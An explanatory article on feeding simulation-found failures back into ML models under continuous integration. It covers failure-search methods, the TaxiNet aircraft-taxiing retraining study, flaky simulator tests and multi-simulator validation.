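# Feeding failures found in simulation back into machine-learning models under continuous integration

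## What the retraining loop is and what it consists of

The retraining loop is the development cycle in which engineers find a failure in simulation, change the model in response and test it again. Engineers who build machine-learning systems for cars, aircraft and robots do much of their testing in simulation, where a crash does no damage. A failure is a situation in which the simulated vehicle hits something, leaves its lane or otherwise breaks a requirement. Part of the cycle comes from software engineering, where teams run automatic tests on every change and turn the bugs they find into further tests. The rest comes from control engineering and statistics, which supply ways of searching a simulator for failures and of designing systems for conditions that nobody can predict exactly.

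### Continuous integration

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of merging changes into one shared copy of a program at least daily, then automatically building and testing it each time. It took shape in the late 1990s within extreme programming, a software development method centered on testing. Before that, as IEEE's *Continuous integration* recounts, teams worked separately for long periods and merged their code near the end of a release, and the merging took an unpredictable amount of time.

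Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) follows one small change from start to finish. A programmer copies the shared code, runs the tests to confirm they pass before editing, and writes a new feature with tests for it. Colleagues have since merged other changes, so the programmer copies the shared code again, and now a test fails. A colleague has moved some logic out of a function and into the code that calls it, updating every existing caller, but the new feature also calls that function and lacks the logic. Each change worked alone, but they fail when combined. The programmer quickly fixes the problem and merges, and a server repeats the build and the tests on a clean machine.

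In Fowler's account of continuous integration, a single failing test fails the build, and a build should take about ten minutes. Teams with slow tests therefore split them into stages. A fast suite runs on every merge, and a slower one, which may take a couple of hours, runs afterwards. When the slow suite catches a bug, the team writes a fast test that would have caught it, so that the bug stays fixed. The retraining loop applies this practice to models.

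### When the thing under test is a trained model

A trained model cannot meet the rule that every test must pass. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that such a model learns its behaviour from data, not from a written specification, and keeps a residual error rate on its test set. They cite an analysis of automotive safety practice in which about 40% of software safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models. If a pedestrian detector is right on 98% of its test images, the other 2% fail on every build, so the team needs a different definition of passing.

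Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked one out. Their system lets a team write conditions on three quantities: the accuracy of the new model, the accuracy of the old one, and the share of predictions on which the two differ. A team might demand that the new model be two percentage points more accurate, or that it change no more than 10% of the old model's predictions. But a test set is only a sample of the cases the model will meet, so any accuracy measured on it is an estimate. The team therefore also chooses an error tolerance ε and an acceptable probability δ of being wrong, and a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of labelled examples it needs:

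N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Judging one model to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes about 46,000 test examples. Reusing the test set raises that number, because the developer learns a little about the test set from each pass or fail result and can fit the next model to it, knowingly or not. A team needs about 157,000 examples to judge 32 successive models at the same tolerance and reliability if the developer sees each result. Renggli and colleagues found shortcuts that cut such numbers by up to a factor of 100 for common conditions. A test set still becomes less reliable with reuse, and their system raises an alarm when it needs replacing.

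A merge gate is the rule by which a team accepts or rejects a changed model. A gate that checks only overall accuracy can let through regressions, which are cases that the old model handled and the new one does not. For example, a model that gains two percentage points may have fixed 5% of the cases and broken another 3%. That trade might be acceptable in a photo-sorting program, but in a car it depends on which cases broke.

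Tests of machine-learning projects also take longer. *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined 269,930 builds from 107 open-source projects. The longest 18%, those of 39.2 minutes or more, took up 80% of all build time, and 39% of them failed. Nearly all of these long builds (98%) came from projects that make machine-learning frameworks and infrastructure, so the study offers little direct evidence about driving models. But even without a simulator, builds of such library code can run far past the ten-minute guideline. Practitioners surveyed in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2025) blamed long durations on model training, heavy data handling and the need for computing power, among other things.

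The biggest difference from ordinary debugging is the repair. A programmer fixes a bug by editing the lines that cause it. A neural network has no such lines, so the team has to change the training data or the training objective, and sometimes also the code around the model, and then retrain. Training adjusts parameters used for every input, so fixing one failure can change the model's behaviour on any input. A team that retests only that failure therefore learns very little about the repair's overall effect.

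### Testing in simulation

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) argues for simulation because testing a self-driving car exhaustively on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous. Each simulated test runs a scenario, which engineers can describe at several levels of abstraction, starting with a functional sketch such as "a car cuts in on the motorway". A simulator can run only a concrete scenario, in which every parameter has a value, including the weather, the positions and speeds of everyone involved, and the moment at which the other car swerves.

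*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form of the search for failures. The tester places the system under test in a simulated environment and chooses disturbances x, such as gusts of wind or a pedestrian's movements. The simulator turns the disturbances into a history of states, f(x). A requirement ψ defines which histories are acceptable, and a failure is any x for which f(x) violates ψ. The tester does not need to know how the system works internally, so the method applies to a neural network with millions of parameters as well as to a simple controller.

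Testers usually write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities behave over time. In one of Corso and colleagues' examples, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally while they are less than 100 feet apart vertically. A program can use such a formula to compute a robustness value, which measures by how much a run satisfied or violated the requirement. In this example, the program subtracts 500 from the horizontal separation and 100 from the vertical separation at each moment and keeps the larger result. The robustness value is the smallest of these results over the whole flight. If the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 160 feet apart vertically at the worst moment, the differences are −50 and 60, so the run passes by 60 feet. If the vertical separation were 80 feet instead, the differences would be −50 and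 −20, and the run would fail by 20 feet.

A search program can use the number to tell whether it is getting closer to a failure, which it cannot do with only a pass or fail result. Corso and colleagues note that the number can change abruptly and that quantities with large magnitudes can dominate it. For aircraft, horizontal distances run to thousands of feet and vertical ones to hundreds, so a search may focus on horizontal distance and neglect vertical distance.

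The oracle is whatever determines whether a run passes or fails. It may be a person watching a replay, a script, or a monitor that evaluates a formula like the one above. An oracle is only as good as the requirement it checks. For example, a car that stops in front of an obstacle and never moves again satisfies a requirement only to keep a safe distance.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for this kind of testing and includes a worked example. A simulated car has to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones that block its lane. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and when the estimate falls below 15 metres, the car starts to change lanes. The car must keep a minimum distance from the cones and must not overshoot the lane change. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down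 vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

This was a closed-loop simulation, in which the model's actions change what happens next. An open-loop test would have shown the network recorded or fixed images and compared its answers with the right ones. Such tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, and one that included the right image would have caught the missed cones. But it could not have shown that the miss leads to a collision rather than a slightly late manoeuvre. Closed-loop simulation also avoids the need to define formally what it means to recognise a traffic cone in an arbitrary image, which nobody can do. Dreossi and colleagues instead judge the network by the requirement "do not hit the cones", which is easy to formalise.

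In a closed-loop simulation, the car under test can act freely, so the situation the tester wanted may never occur. If the car brakes early, a vehicle scripted to cut in front of it arrives at the wrong moment. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) compares simulated traffic that keeps replanning with traffic that follows a fixed plan, and reports a 23% higher rate of successfully staged scenarios with replanning. The comparison covers only four scenarios, and replanning made a significant difference in two of them. The paper calls the fixed traffic "open-loop", although the car under test drove in closed loop throughout.

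### How failures are found

Random sampling is the simplest search method. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution meant to resemble real conditions, runs them and counts the failures. Dreossi and colleagues tried 1,000 random settings on a network trained to balance a pole on a cart, and it failed in 38. The method is unbiased and runs easily on many machines at once, but it becomes impractical as systems improve. If a car fails in one scenario out of 100,000, the tester needs about 100,000 simulations, on average, to find each failure.

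Falsification searches for a failure by minimising the robustness value. It tries some scenarios, moves towards those with lower values, and stops when the value drops below zero. Standard optimisers such as simulated annealing, evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimisation can run this search without access to the system's internals. The search produces a counterexample but does not show how often similar failures would occur, which is a weakness when the system is a car in city traffic. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, remark that in such surroundings it is trivial to show that failures exist, and that their frequency and relative likelihood matter more.

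Cross-entropy sampling falls between random sampling and falsification. It starts with a distribution close to the realistic one and draws a batch of scenarios. Then it refits the distribution to the scenarios that failed or, if none did, to the lowest-scoring fraction, and draws again. After several rounds, most samples are near failures. Because the tester knows how the sampling distribution differs from the realistic one, they can weight each failure to correct for the difference and use the weighted count to estimate the true failure probability.

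Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It builds a scenario one time step at a time, often with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program picks each disturbance and gets a larger reward for probable disturbances than for improbable ones, with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. The article *Adaptive Stress Testing* explains that likely failures matter because engineers cannot completely eliminate failures in driving and need to know which ones to expect. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a ship's collision-avoidance system, using a learned policy to steer several other vessels into the ship's path. They could also make the policy work against another version of the system. This matters for CI, where the system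 changes with every merge and training a new adversary each time would take a lot of computation.

To mine driving logs, a team searches its recordings for crashes, hard braking or moments when a human took over, and rebuilds them in the simulator. Dreossi and colleagues did something similar with a single collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017, in which a driver turning left hit a self-driving car hidden from view by two lanes of stopped traffic. They wrote a short program that recreated the junction with varying starting positions, and used it to work out how much advance warning a "smart intersection" would have to give for the car to avoid the crash reliably. Unlike a failure found by search, a failure from a log is already known to be possible in the real world. However, a new model may fail in ways that don't appear in any existing log.

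### The steps of the loop

All these methods end with a failure scenario, one in which the system violates its stated requirement. The rest of the loop turns it into a better model:

1. Find a failure scenario.
2. Confirm it. Run it again, check that the situation is physically possible and that the fault lies with the model and not the simulator, and set aside flaky scenarios, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail although nobody has changed anything.
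3. Explain it. Work out which conditions bring the failure on and which part of the system is responsible.
4. Choose a remedy.
5. Retrain the model, or redesign the system around a new set of assumptions.
6. Retest on the original failure, on cases that the old model handled, and on scenarios that played no part in the repair.
7. Merge the new model if it passes the merge gate, and keep the failure scenario as a permanent test.

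A team may leave the loop at several points. In step 3, it may find an ordinary programming error or a requirement that no vehicle could meet, and the right response then does not involve training. If the model or its design assumptions are at fault, the team has two remedies.

One option is new training data. For the car and the cones, the team would generate images of cones in front of orange vehicles, label them and use them to train the already trained network further, which is called post-training. The team would use the explanation from step 3 to decide what the images should contain. If the problem is low contrast between cone and background, orange vehicles are one example of it and an orange wall would be another.

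The other remedy is a new uncertainty set, which is the set of conditions, or of probability distributions, that engineers design a system to handle. Robust optimisation picks the decision or model that does best in the worst case within that set. In the cone example, the designers had in effect assumed that the network would report the cones in time for a lane change at 15 metres. They could instead require the manoeuvre to succeed for any first report between, say, 8 and 15 metres, using the crash as evidence for the lower figure. The network would stay the same, but the car would approach obstacles more slowly. Such caution is the usual drawback of this remedy. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a robust model may be extremely conservative and therefore perform poorly. New data has a different weakness, since it helps only as far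 as the model generalises from the examples the team thought to add.

### Where the two halves come from

Aman Sinha's Stanford thesis, *Safety-critical machine learning* (2020), covers robust design and failure search in separate parts. The first part trains models to perform well across uncertainty sets around the distribution that produced the data. When the sets are small and bounded, as with slight alterations to images, Sinha obtains certified robustness with negligible drawbacks. When uncertainty is large, Sinha uses synthetic data to learn how to balance safety against performance, and demonstrates the result on real one-tenth-scale racing cars. The second part simulates rare events to estimate how often a finished system fails. The abstract does not describe any step that feeds the failures from the second part back into the uncertainty sets of the first.

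The neural bridge sampling paper, by Sinha, O'Kelly and others, from the same year, comes closer to joining them. It offers its test method as a tool for "continuous integration and rapid engineering design", and leaves the automated repair of reinforcement-learning agents to future work. The method assumes that the tester already knows the distribution of operating conditions, so it can find only failures that this distribution covers. The paper suggests addressing errors in the distribution separately, through worst-case analysis over an uncertainty set. Dreossi and colleagues had by then released a toolkit that connected failure search to retraining through new data, but the user still chose how to sample and what to add. The National Academies' 2025 report still lists new learning algorithms for scenario-based, safety-critical machine learning as a research gap.

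## One complete pass through the loop: an aircraft taxiing network

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues found failures in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing program that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway, then retrained its neural network. The researchers, from Boeing and two University of California campuses, used the VerifAI toolkit of Dreossi and colleagues. They reported both the attempts that improved the network and those that made it worse.

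TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy, but researchers still use taxiing as a benchmark. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) do so in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They note that other researchers have since formally verified a simplified version, in which a learned image generator replaces the camera and the aircraft only has to stay on a runway 20 metres wide. The proof covers the generated images, so it applies to a real camera only as far as the generator resembles one.

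### The system and its requirement

A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward. A neural network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (CTE), which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

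Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. After the first round of experiments, Boeing disclosed the training settings. The researchers then trained their own copy, repeated the experiments, and got qualitatively the same results. All the numbers below come from the repeated experiments.

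Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. For many tests the researchers wanted the aircraft to start further out, so they also wrote a weaker version. In temporal logic the two are:

always: □(CTE ≤ 1.5)

eventually: ◇[0,10] □(CTE ≤ 1.5)

The square means "from this moment on" and the diamond means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds". Under the weaker requirement, the aircraft therefore has 10 seconds to reach the 1.5-metre band and must then stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds.

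The robustness value of the stricter requirement is 1.5 minus the largest deviation in the run, in metres. For the weaker one, only deviations after the tenth second count, because an aircraft that enters the band earlier and stays there is still inside it at that point. An aircraft that starts 8 metres out and strays no more than 1.1 metres from the centreline after the tenth second passes the weaker requirement with a robustness value of 0.4. If it swerved to 3.5 metres at the twentieth second, the value would be −2.

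### Finding the failures

The researchers described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which a user defines a distribution over scenes instead of a single scene. Each scenario had six parameters: two for the aircraft's starting position, and one each for its orientation, cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The X-Plane flight simulator rendered the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion, so the simulations were closed-loop. An earlier version of the tests also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but the researchers dropped it because it had almost no effect.

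The program sampled the time of day evenly between 6 am and 6 pm. Two-thirds of the scenarios had no rain. The rest had rain at 25% to 100% of the maximum, because X-Plane did not seem to render any below about 25%. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and pointing up to 30° off course. Fremont and colleagues chose these ranges so that an aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds, since otherwise the test itself would have caused some of the failures.

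TaxiNet met the weaker requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Failures were so common that the researchers did not need an optimiser to find them. Testing still took more than 33 hours of simulated taxiing, at 30 seconds per run, and the first retrained network went through about as many runs.

### Working out the causes

VerifAI records each run's scenario parameters and robustness value in a table. It can cluster the table's entries automatically, but there were so few parameters that the researchers plotted performance against each one and inspected the plots instead.

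The plot for runway position had an obvious dip. Aircraft that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway typically ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. On the airport map, another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and the centreline and edge markings are obscured there in the simulated images.

Time of day mattered too. TaxiNet passed almost every run in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light is dim. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better under the cloud. Bright light could not explain the worse results under a clear afternoon sky, since TaxiNet performed very well at noon. When the researchers compared images from different hours, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow, which clouds make much fainter, enters the picture shortly after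 noon and moves across it during the afternoon.

They tested this idea by fixing the aircraft's position, removing the clouds and varying only the time of day. They ran the series once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off, which would be impossible on a real runway. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon in the usual series, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows.

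He, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in a centreline-tracking network of the same design (*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*). Its success rate stayed high from about 9 am to 1 pm and then fell sharply, which they attribute to the wing's shadow. The network's developers had trained it on images from 9 am, so it had presumably seen few shadows like those in the afternoon.

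The search could not identify the shadow as the cause because the shadow was not one of its six parameters. It could only show that the network performed badly at certain combinations of time of day and cloud cover. A person had to look at the images to work out that the shadow was the cause.

The researchers also had to find out which part of TaxiNet was at fault, since a poor controller can steer an aircraft off course even with perfect information. They reran the failure scenarios, replacing the network's estimates with the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so they concluded that the network's inaccurate estimates had caused all the failures.

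Corso and colleagues describe a more general version of this substitution, which runs the search once with a perfect learned component and once with one that performs as badly as possible. If a scenario fails even with the perfect component, something else caused the failure, and if it passes even with the bad one, the component's mistakes do no harm there. Better predictions could prevent a failure only in the remaining scenarios.

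The TaxiNet test shows that accurate estimates would have been enough to prevent the failures, but not that retraining was the only possible repair. A controller that tolerated larger errors might also have avoided some of them. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) examined a TaxiNet network with publicly available training data and found that the size of its errors was a poor predictor of whether the aircraft would leave the runway. From some starting positions, the aircraft stayed on the runway despite large errors, while from others, small errors built up until it left. Selecting training images by prediction error alone would therefore have picked many of the wrong ones.

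### Retraining on new images

Fremont and colleagues began with the simplest remedy, a completely new training set. They drew scenarios from the same program they had used for testing, took one image from each and labelled it with the true position. They kept the size of the set and the training settings the same, so any improvement had to come from the choice of images.

They then drew a second set with a Halton sequence, a fixed series of points that fills a range evenly, whereas random points leave clumps and gaps. For a third, they gave extra weight to the parts of the runway where the network did badly. These were the results:

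| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain came from varied training images. Random images from the whole range of conditions raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, and performance became consistent across the day and for every type of cloud. The researchers' diagnosis explained the failures, but the repair did not depend on it, since they had put no special emphasis on afternoon shadows.

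The network trained on evenly spread images left the runway about one-sixth as often as the one trained on randomly sampled images. Over 4,000 runs, that would be 24 departures instead of 156, a difference far too large to be luck in the test runs. Their success rates differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance over that many runs, so a merge gate that counted only passes and failures would have treated the two networks as near equals.

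Neither network could handle the intersection, so this time the researchers used their diagnosis to change the mix of training images. They raised the share from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%. The new network rarely left the runway near the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the two other retrained networks. The total number of images was unchanged, so the remaining 1,200 metres now supplied 15% of them instead of 60%. Fremont and colleagues suggest that further progress might need larger training sets.

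This was the best result in the study, but 14% of runs still failed, a rate the researchers call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They went through the loop only once and left further rounds to future work. They also tested on the same runway that supplied the training images, so the 86% success rate is weak evidence of how the system would perform at other airports.

### Learning where the network fails

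To give the intersection extra weight, somebody had to read a graph and choose the new percentages by hand. The researchers also had a program learn a failure distribution by cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly refits the sampling distribution to the scenarios that failed. Corso and colleagues give the update as:

θ′ = argmax over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ 1{c(xᵢ) < ε} · [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ; φ)] · log q(xᵢ; θ)

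Here x₁ to x_N are the scenarios in the current batch, c is a score such as the robustness value, and ε is the threshold below which a scenario counts as a failure. The indicator 1{…} is 1 for failures and 0 for passing runs, so only failures count. The original distribution is p, and the distribution that produced the batch is q, with parameters φ. The weight p/q corrects for the difference between the two distributions. The result, θ′, sets the distribution for the next batch.

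According to Scenic's documentation, VerifAI's sampler uses piecewise-constant distributions, which divide a range into buckets and give each bucket a probability. With equal buckets, the formula sets each bucket's new probability to its share of the weighted failures. If the runway has ten buckets and 12 of the first 20 failures fall into one of them, that bucket's probability rises from 10% to 60%. In the next batch, each failure there gets a weight of 10/60, or one-sixth, to make up for the extra runs.

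Fremont and colleagues applied the sampler to the network they had retrained on random images. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler assigned 79% of the probability to starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400, and 5% to those in the first 200 metres. The network performed worst in these places, and the sampler found them without a map or a graph.

However, the 79% must overestimate the true share of failures that start between 1,400 and 1,600 metres. The network failed in 18% of ordinary runs, and only 10% of ordinary runs start in that range. Even if all of those had failed, they would account for only about 56% of failures. A sampler can overestimate the share if it omits the weights or searches for the lowest scores instead of all failures, and Scenic's documentation does describe a search that concentrates on values with the lowest scores. *Model-based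 Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) similarly describes falsification methods in general as tending to converge on one failure mode instead of exploring the whole distribution.

Scenic's code sets up a separate distribution for each parameter, so the sampler also cannot represent a combination such as "afternoon and clear sky". For the original network's shadow problem, it could have learned to favour afternoons and clear skies separately, but not that the failures needed both. These limitations matter little to an engineer who wants to know where to look, but they matter more when the distribution supplies training data, because most of the images will then come from one trouble spot.

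### Adding failures to the old training set

The most direct way to feed failures back, post-training on the old training set with images of the failures added, did not work for TaxiNet. Dreossi and colleagues had described this kind of augmentation with counterexamples as an effective way to improve a model.

Fremont and colleagues started from the network trained on random images, with its 82% success rate. They enlarged its training and validation sets by 20% and trained it for 20 more epochs, or passes through the data. They did this separately with three kinds of extra image:

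- More random images from the generic scenario raised the success rate to 85%.
- Images from the learned failure distribution left it at 82%.
- Images from the runway intersection, between 1,350 and 1,550 metres, lowered it to 73%.

The random images served as a control. In the middle result, the network stayed at 82%, which was worse than it would have done with the same number of ordinary images. Without the control, a team might have concluded that the failure images did no harm. The intersection images made the network worse than if the researchers had left it alone.

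The intersection's share of the training set does not appear to have been too large. After the addition, about 25% of the images came from those 200 metres of runway, roughly the same share as in the set that produced the best network, which had an 86% success rate. The best network's set also had far fewer images of the rest of the runway.

The two networks differed in other ways. The researchers trained the better one on an entirely new training set and used the generic validation set, the images held back to monitor training. For the worse one, they continued training an existing network and also added intersection images to the validation set. Either difference might have mattered, and so might chance, since the study gives one result per recipe and does not separate these causes. It does show that a team cannot assume that training a model on its own failures will improve it.

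Chakraborty and colleagues had more success four years later. They computed the set of starting positions and conditions from which their TaxiNet network would steer the aircraft off the runway within 10 seconds. They then labelled images from this failure region with the true positions and added them to the original training data, which they kept so that the network would not forget what it had learned. They had to upsample the failure images so that there were enough of them to influence training.

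The failure region shrank by 20%. On a different runway, the new network's prediction error was 10% lower over 125 random trajectories, but the old network still did better from some starting positions. The researchers cite this as an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. Some of the remaining failures happened where another runway merged from the right, a layout the added images had not shown.

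They compared the retrained network only with the original, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger training set, as it did in the TaxiNet control, and not from the failures themselves. Like Fremont and colleagues, they stopped after one round.

In the same study, a remedy that left the network unchanged shrank the failure region more. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise images that lead to failure, and had the aircraft slow down whenever it flagged one. This reduced the failure region by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83% of the space they examined.

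## Confirming a failure and finding its cause

Fremont and colleagues diagnosed TaxiNet with well over a thousand failed runs and only six parameters to compare. A team testing a better system may have a single failed run, in a scenario with dozens of factors, and the model may not be at fault. The simulator may have behaved oddly, the crash may have been unavoidable, or the code around the model may contain a bug. Engineers can check these possibilities in turn, but they should start by rerunning the scenario. Every later check compares runs, so they first need to know how much the results vary when nothing has been changed.

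### Rerunning the scenario

Simulated tests are easier to replicate than road tests (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, 2022), but running the same scenario twice does not always give the same result.

Measured rates of flakiness range from almost nothing to more than half of all tests. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in the driving simulator CARLA. They found that 31.3% were potentially flaky, even though they had frozen the driving model and controlled its randomness. In one scenario, the car met another car at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it crossed safely, got stuck, hit the other car, or got stuck and then caused several collisions.

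Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, later used a newer version of CARLA and a different set of scenarios, and found that 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 were flaky, though with a different driving system and easier traffic. Both studies counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changed between runs. A scenario that always ends in a crash therefore counts as flaky if it sometimes has one collision and sometimes two. The share of scenarios that switch between pass and fail may be lower. Even so, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that up to 74% of tests changed verdict in some driving set-ups.

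In the later CARLA study, Osikowicz and colleagues compared the sensor readings and driving commands from repeated runs to find where they first differed. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the first difference appeared within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is the way the simulator sets up a scenario. Small differences at the start can grow. In some runs of one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car pulled ahead before cutting in, and the car under test crashed badly and had to stop. In other runs, the neighbouring car was still behind when it cut in, and the collision was mild enough for the car under test to finish its route.

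How many reruns a team needs depends on how often the scenario fails. If it fails with probability p on each run, the probability that it passes n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A scenario that fails 30% of the time passes all of five reruns with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. About one in six such failures would therefore look like a false alarm, and the same share would seem fixed after a retraining that had changed nothing. The team would need 13 reruns to bring that probability below 1%.

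Accepting only failures that recur on every rerun can wrongly discard intermittent ones. A scenario that fails 90% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five reruns in a row, so this rule would discard about 41% of such failures. Many of them deserve attention, because real traffic varies too, and a car that crashes in 30% of nearly identical situations has a serious weakness. It makes more sense to record the failure rate than to label a failure as real or not, and to discard a flaky failure only if the variation comes from something that could not happen on a road.

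Reruns take a lot of computing time. Birchler and colleagues note that one driving scenario can easily take several minutes, whereas an ordinary software test takes seconds or less. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, to learn how flaky the simulator is. At five minutes per run, this would take 25 hours on one machine, and rerunning 100 discovered failures ten times each would take another 83. Amini and colleagues studied using a trained classifier to identify flaky tests from fewer runs.

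### Asking whether any controller could have passed

A failure can be repeatable because no controller could have avoided it. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs v²/(2a), or about 14 metres, to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

Such a calculation takes almost no time, but it leaves out steering. A more thorough check is to run the scenario with a reference driver that gets every object's true position from the simulator. If the reference driver passes, the failure was avoidable, at least with perfect information. The rerun of TaxiNet with true position and heading errors was such a check. A crash is weaker evidence that the failure was unavoidable, because a better driver might have passed. The team also has to consider what the sensors could have detected, because a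 reference driver can slow down in time for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, whom a camera could not see.

Some failures happen because a test breaks an assumption about how people will use the system. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, call these spurious. One of their examples is an autopilot that must reach a desired altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. Random testing produced many failures, and it was unclear whether the autopilot was at fault. Their program learned from the test results that the autopilot fails if the nose control stays at −28 or below and the throttle at 0.1 or below for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, the pilot has to set the throttle high enough and keep the nose from pointing down in order to climb, so the tests that met these conditions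 did not reveal a fault.

To learn such rules without simulating every test, Jodat and colleagues train several quick models to predict test results, use whichever is most accurate at the time, and run the real simulation when a prediction is too uncertain. They then fit if-then rules to the results. On average, the rules were 83% accurate in predicting whether a test would fail. They identified 88% of failures, but 28% of the tests they marked as failures passed. The rules describe only when the system fails, so an expert still has to decide whether a rule describes misuse or a defect, which takes time and knowledge of the system.

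If a team skips this check, it may train a model on tasks that nobody could perform. A driving model penalized for unavoidable collisions may learn to drive very slowly past every parked van. But the team should not simply delete spurious failures. Pilots make mistakes and sensors break, so Jodat and colleagues recommend using the rules to build safeguards against invalid inputs.

### Trying a second simulator

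In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one driving model in three simulators on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. A team using only one of these simulators would have recorded a pass or a failure depending on which one it chose.

MultiSim looks for failures that do not depend on the simulator. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to find difficult roads, repeatedly combining and altering the most promising candidates. Each road runs in two simulators and receives four scores: how far the car strayed from the lane centre in each simulator, how much these two results differed, and how different the road is from those already tried. The search favours roads on which the car does similarly badly in both simulators. A run fails if the car strays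 more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre.

Sorokin and colleagues then took a sample of the failures and tested them in the third simulator, which the search had not used. They ran each test five times and called the failure valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method called digital siblings, which searches in two simulators separately and then swaps their tests, averaged 65%.

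The comparison with single simulators is slightly uneven, because a failure found in one simulator had to recur in both of the others, whereas MultiSim had already removed roads on which its two simulators disagreed. Still, more than half of the failures from the single-simulator searches did not recur in both other simulators, so a team that retrained on all of them would spend much of its effort on cases that may be specific to one simulator.

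The results also depended heavily on which simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for DAVE-2, a network that steers directly from camera images, but only 25% were valid for TCP, a network that also uses planned waypoints. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP. Searches in one simulator generally found more failures in total, and for DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair. A team could therefore reasonably search in one simulator and use another only to confirm the failures it finds.

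Rerunning more than 6,000 failing tests to validate them took a little over 25 hours, compared with about 1,395 hours for the searches. Preparing for the reruns can take much more work, since a driving model may fail in an unfamiliar simulator simply because the images look different. TCP failed consistently in all three simulators until the researchers retrained it on data from each of them. They also needed a second computer, because Udacity would not run on the Windows machine they used for BeamNG. Osikowicz and colleagues found that moving driving systems built for CARLA to MetaDrive would require substantial adaptation, because the sensors and data formats differ.

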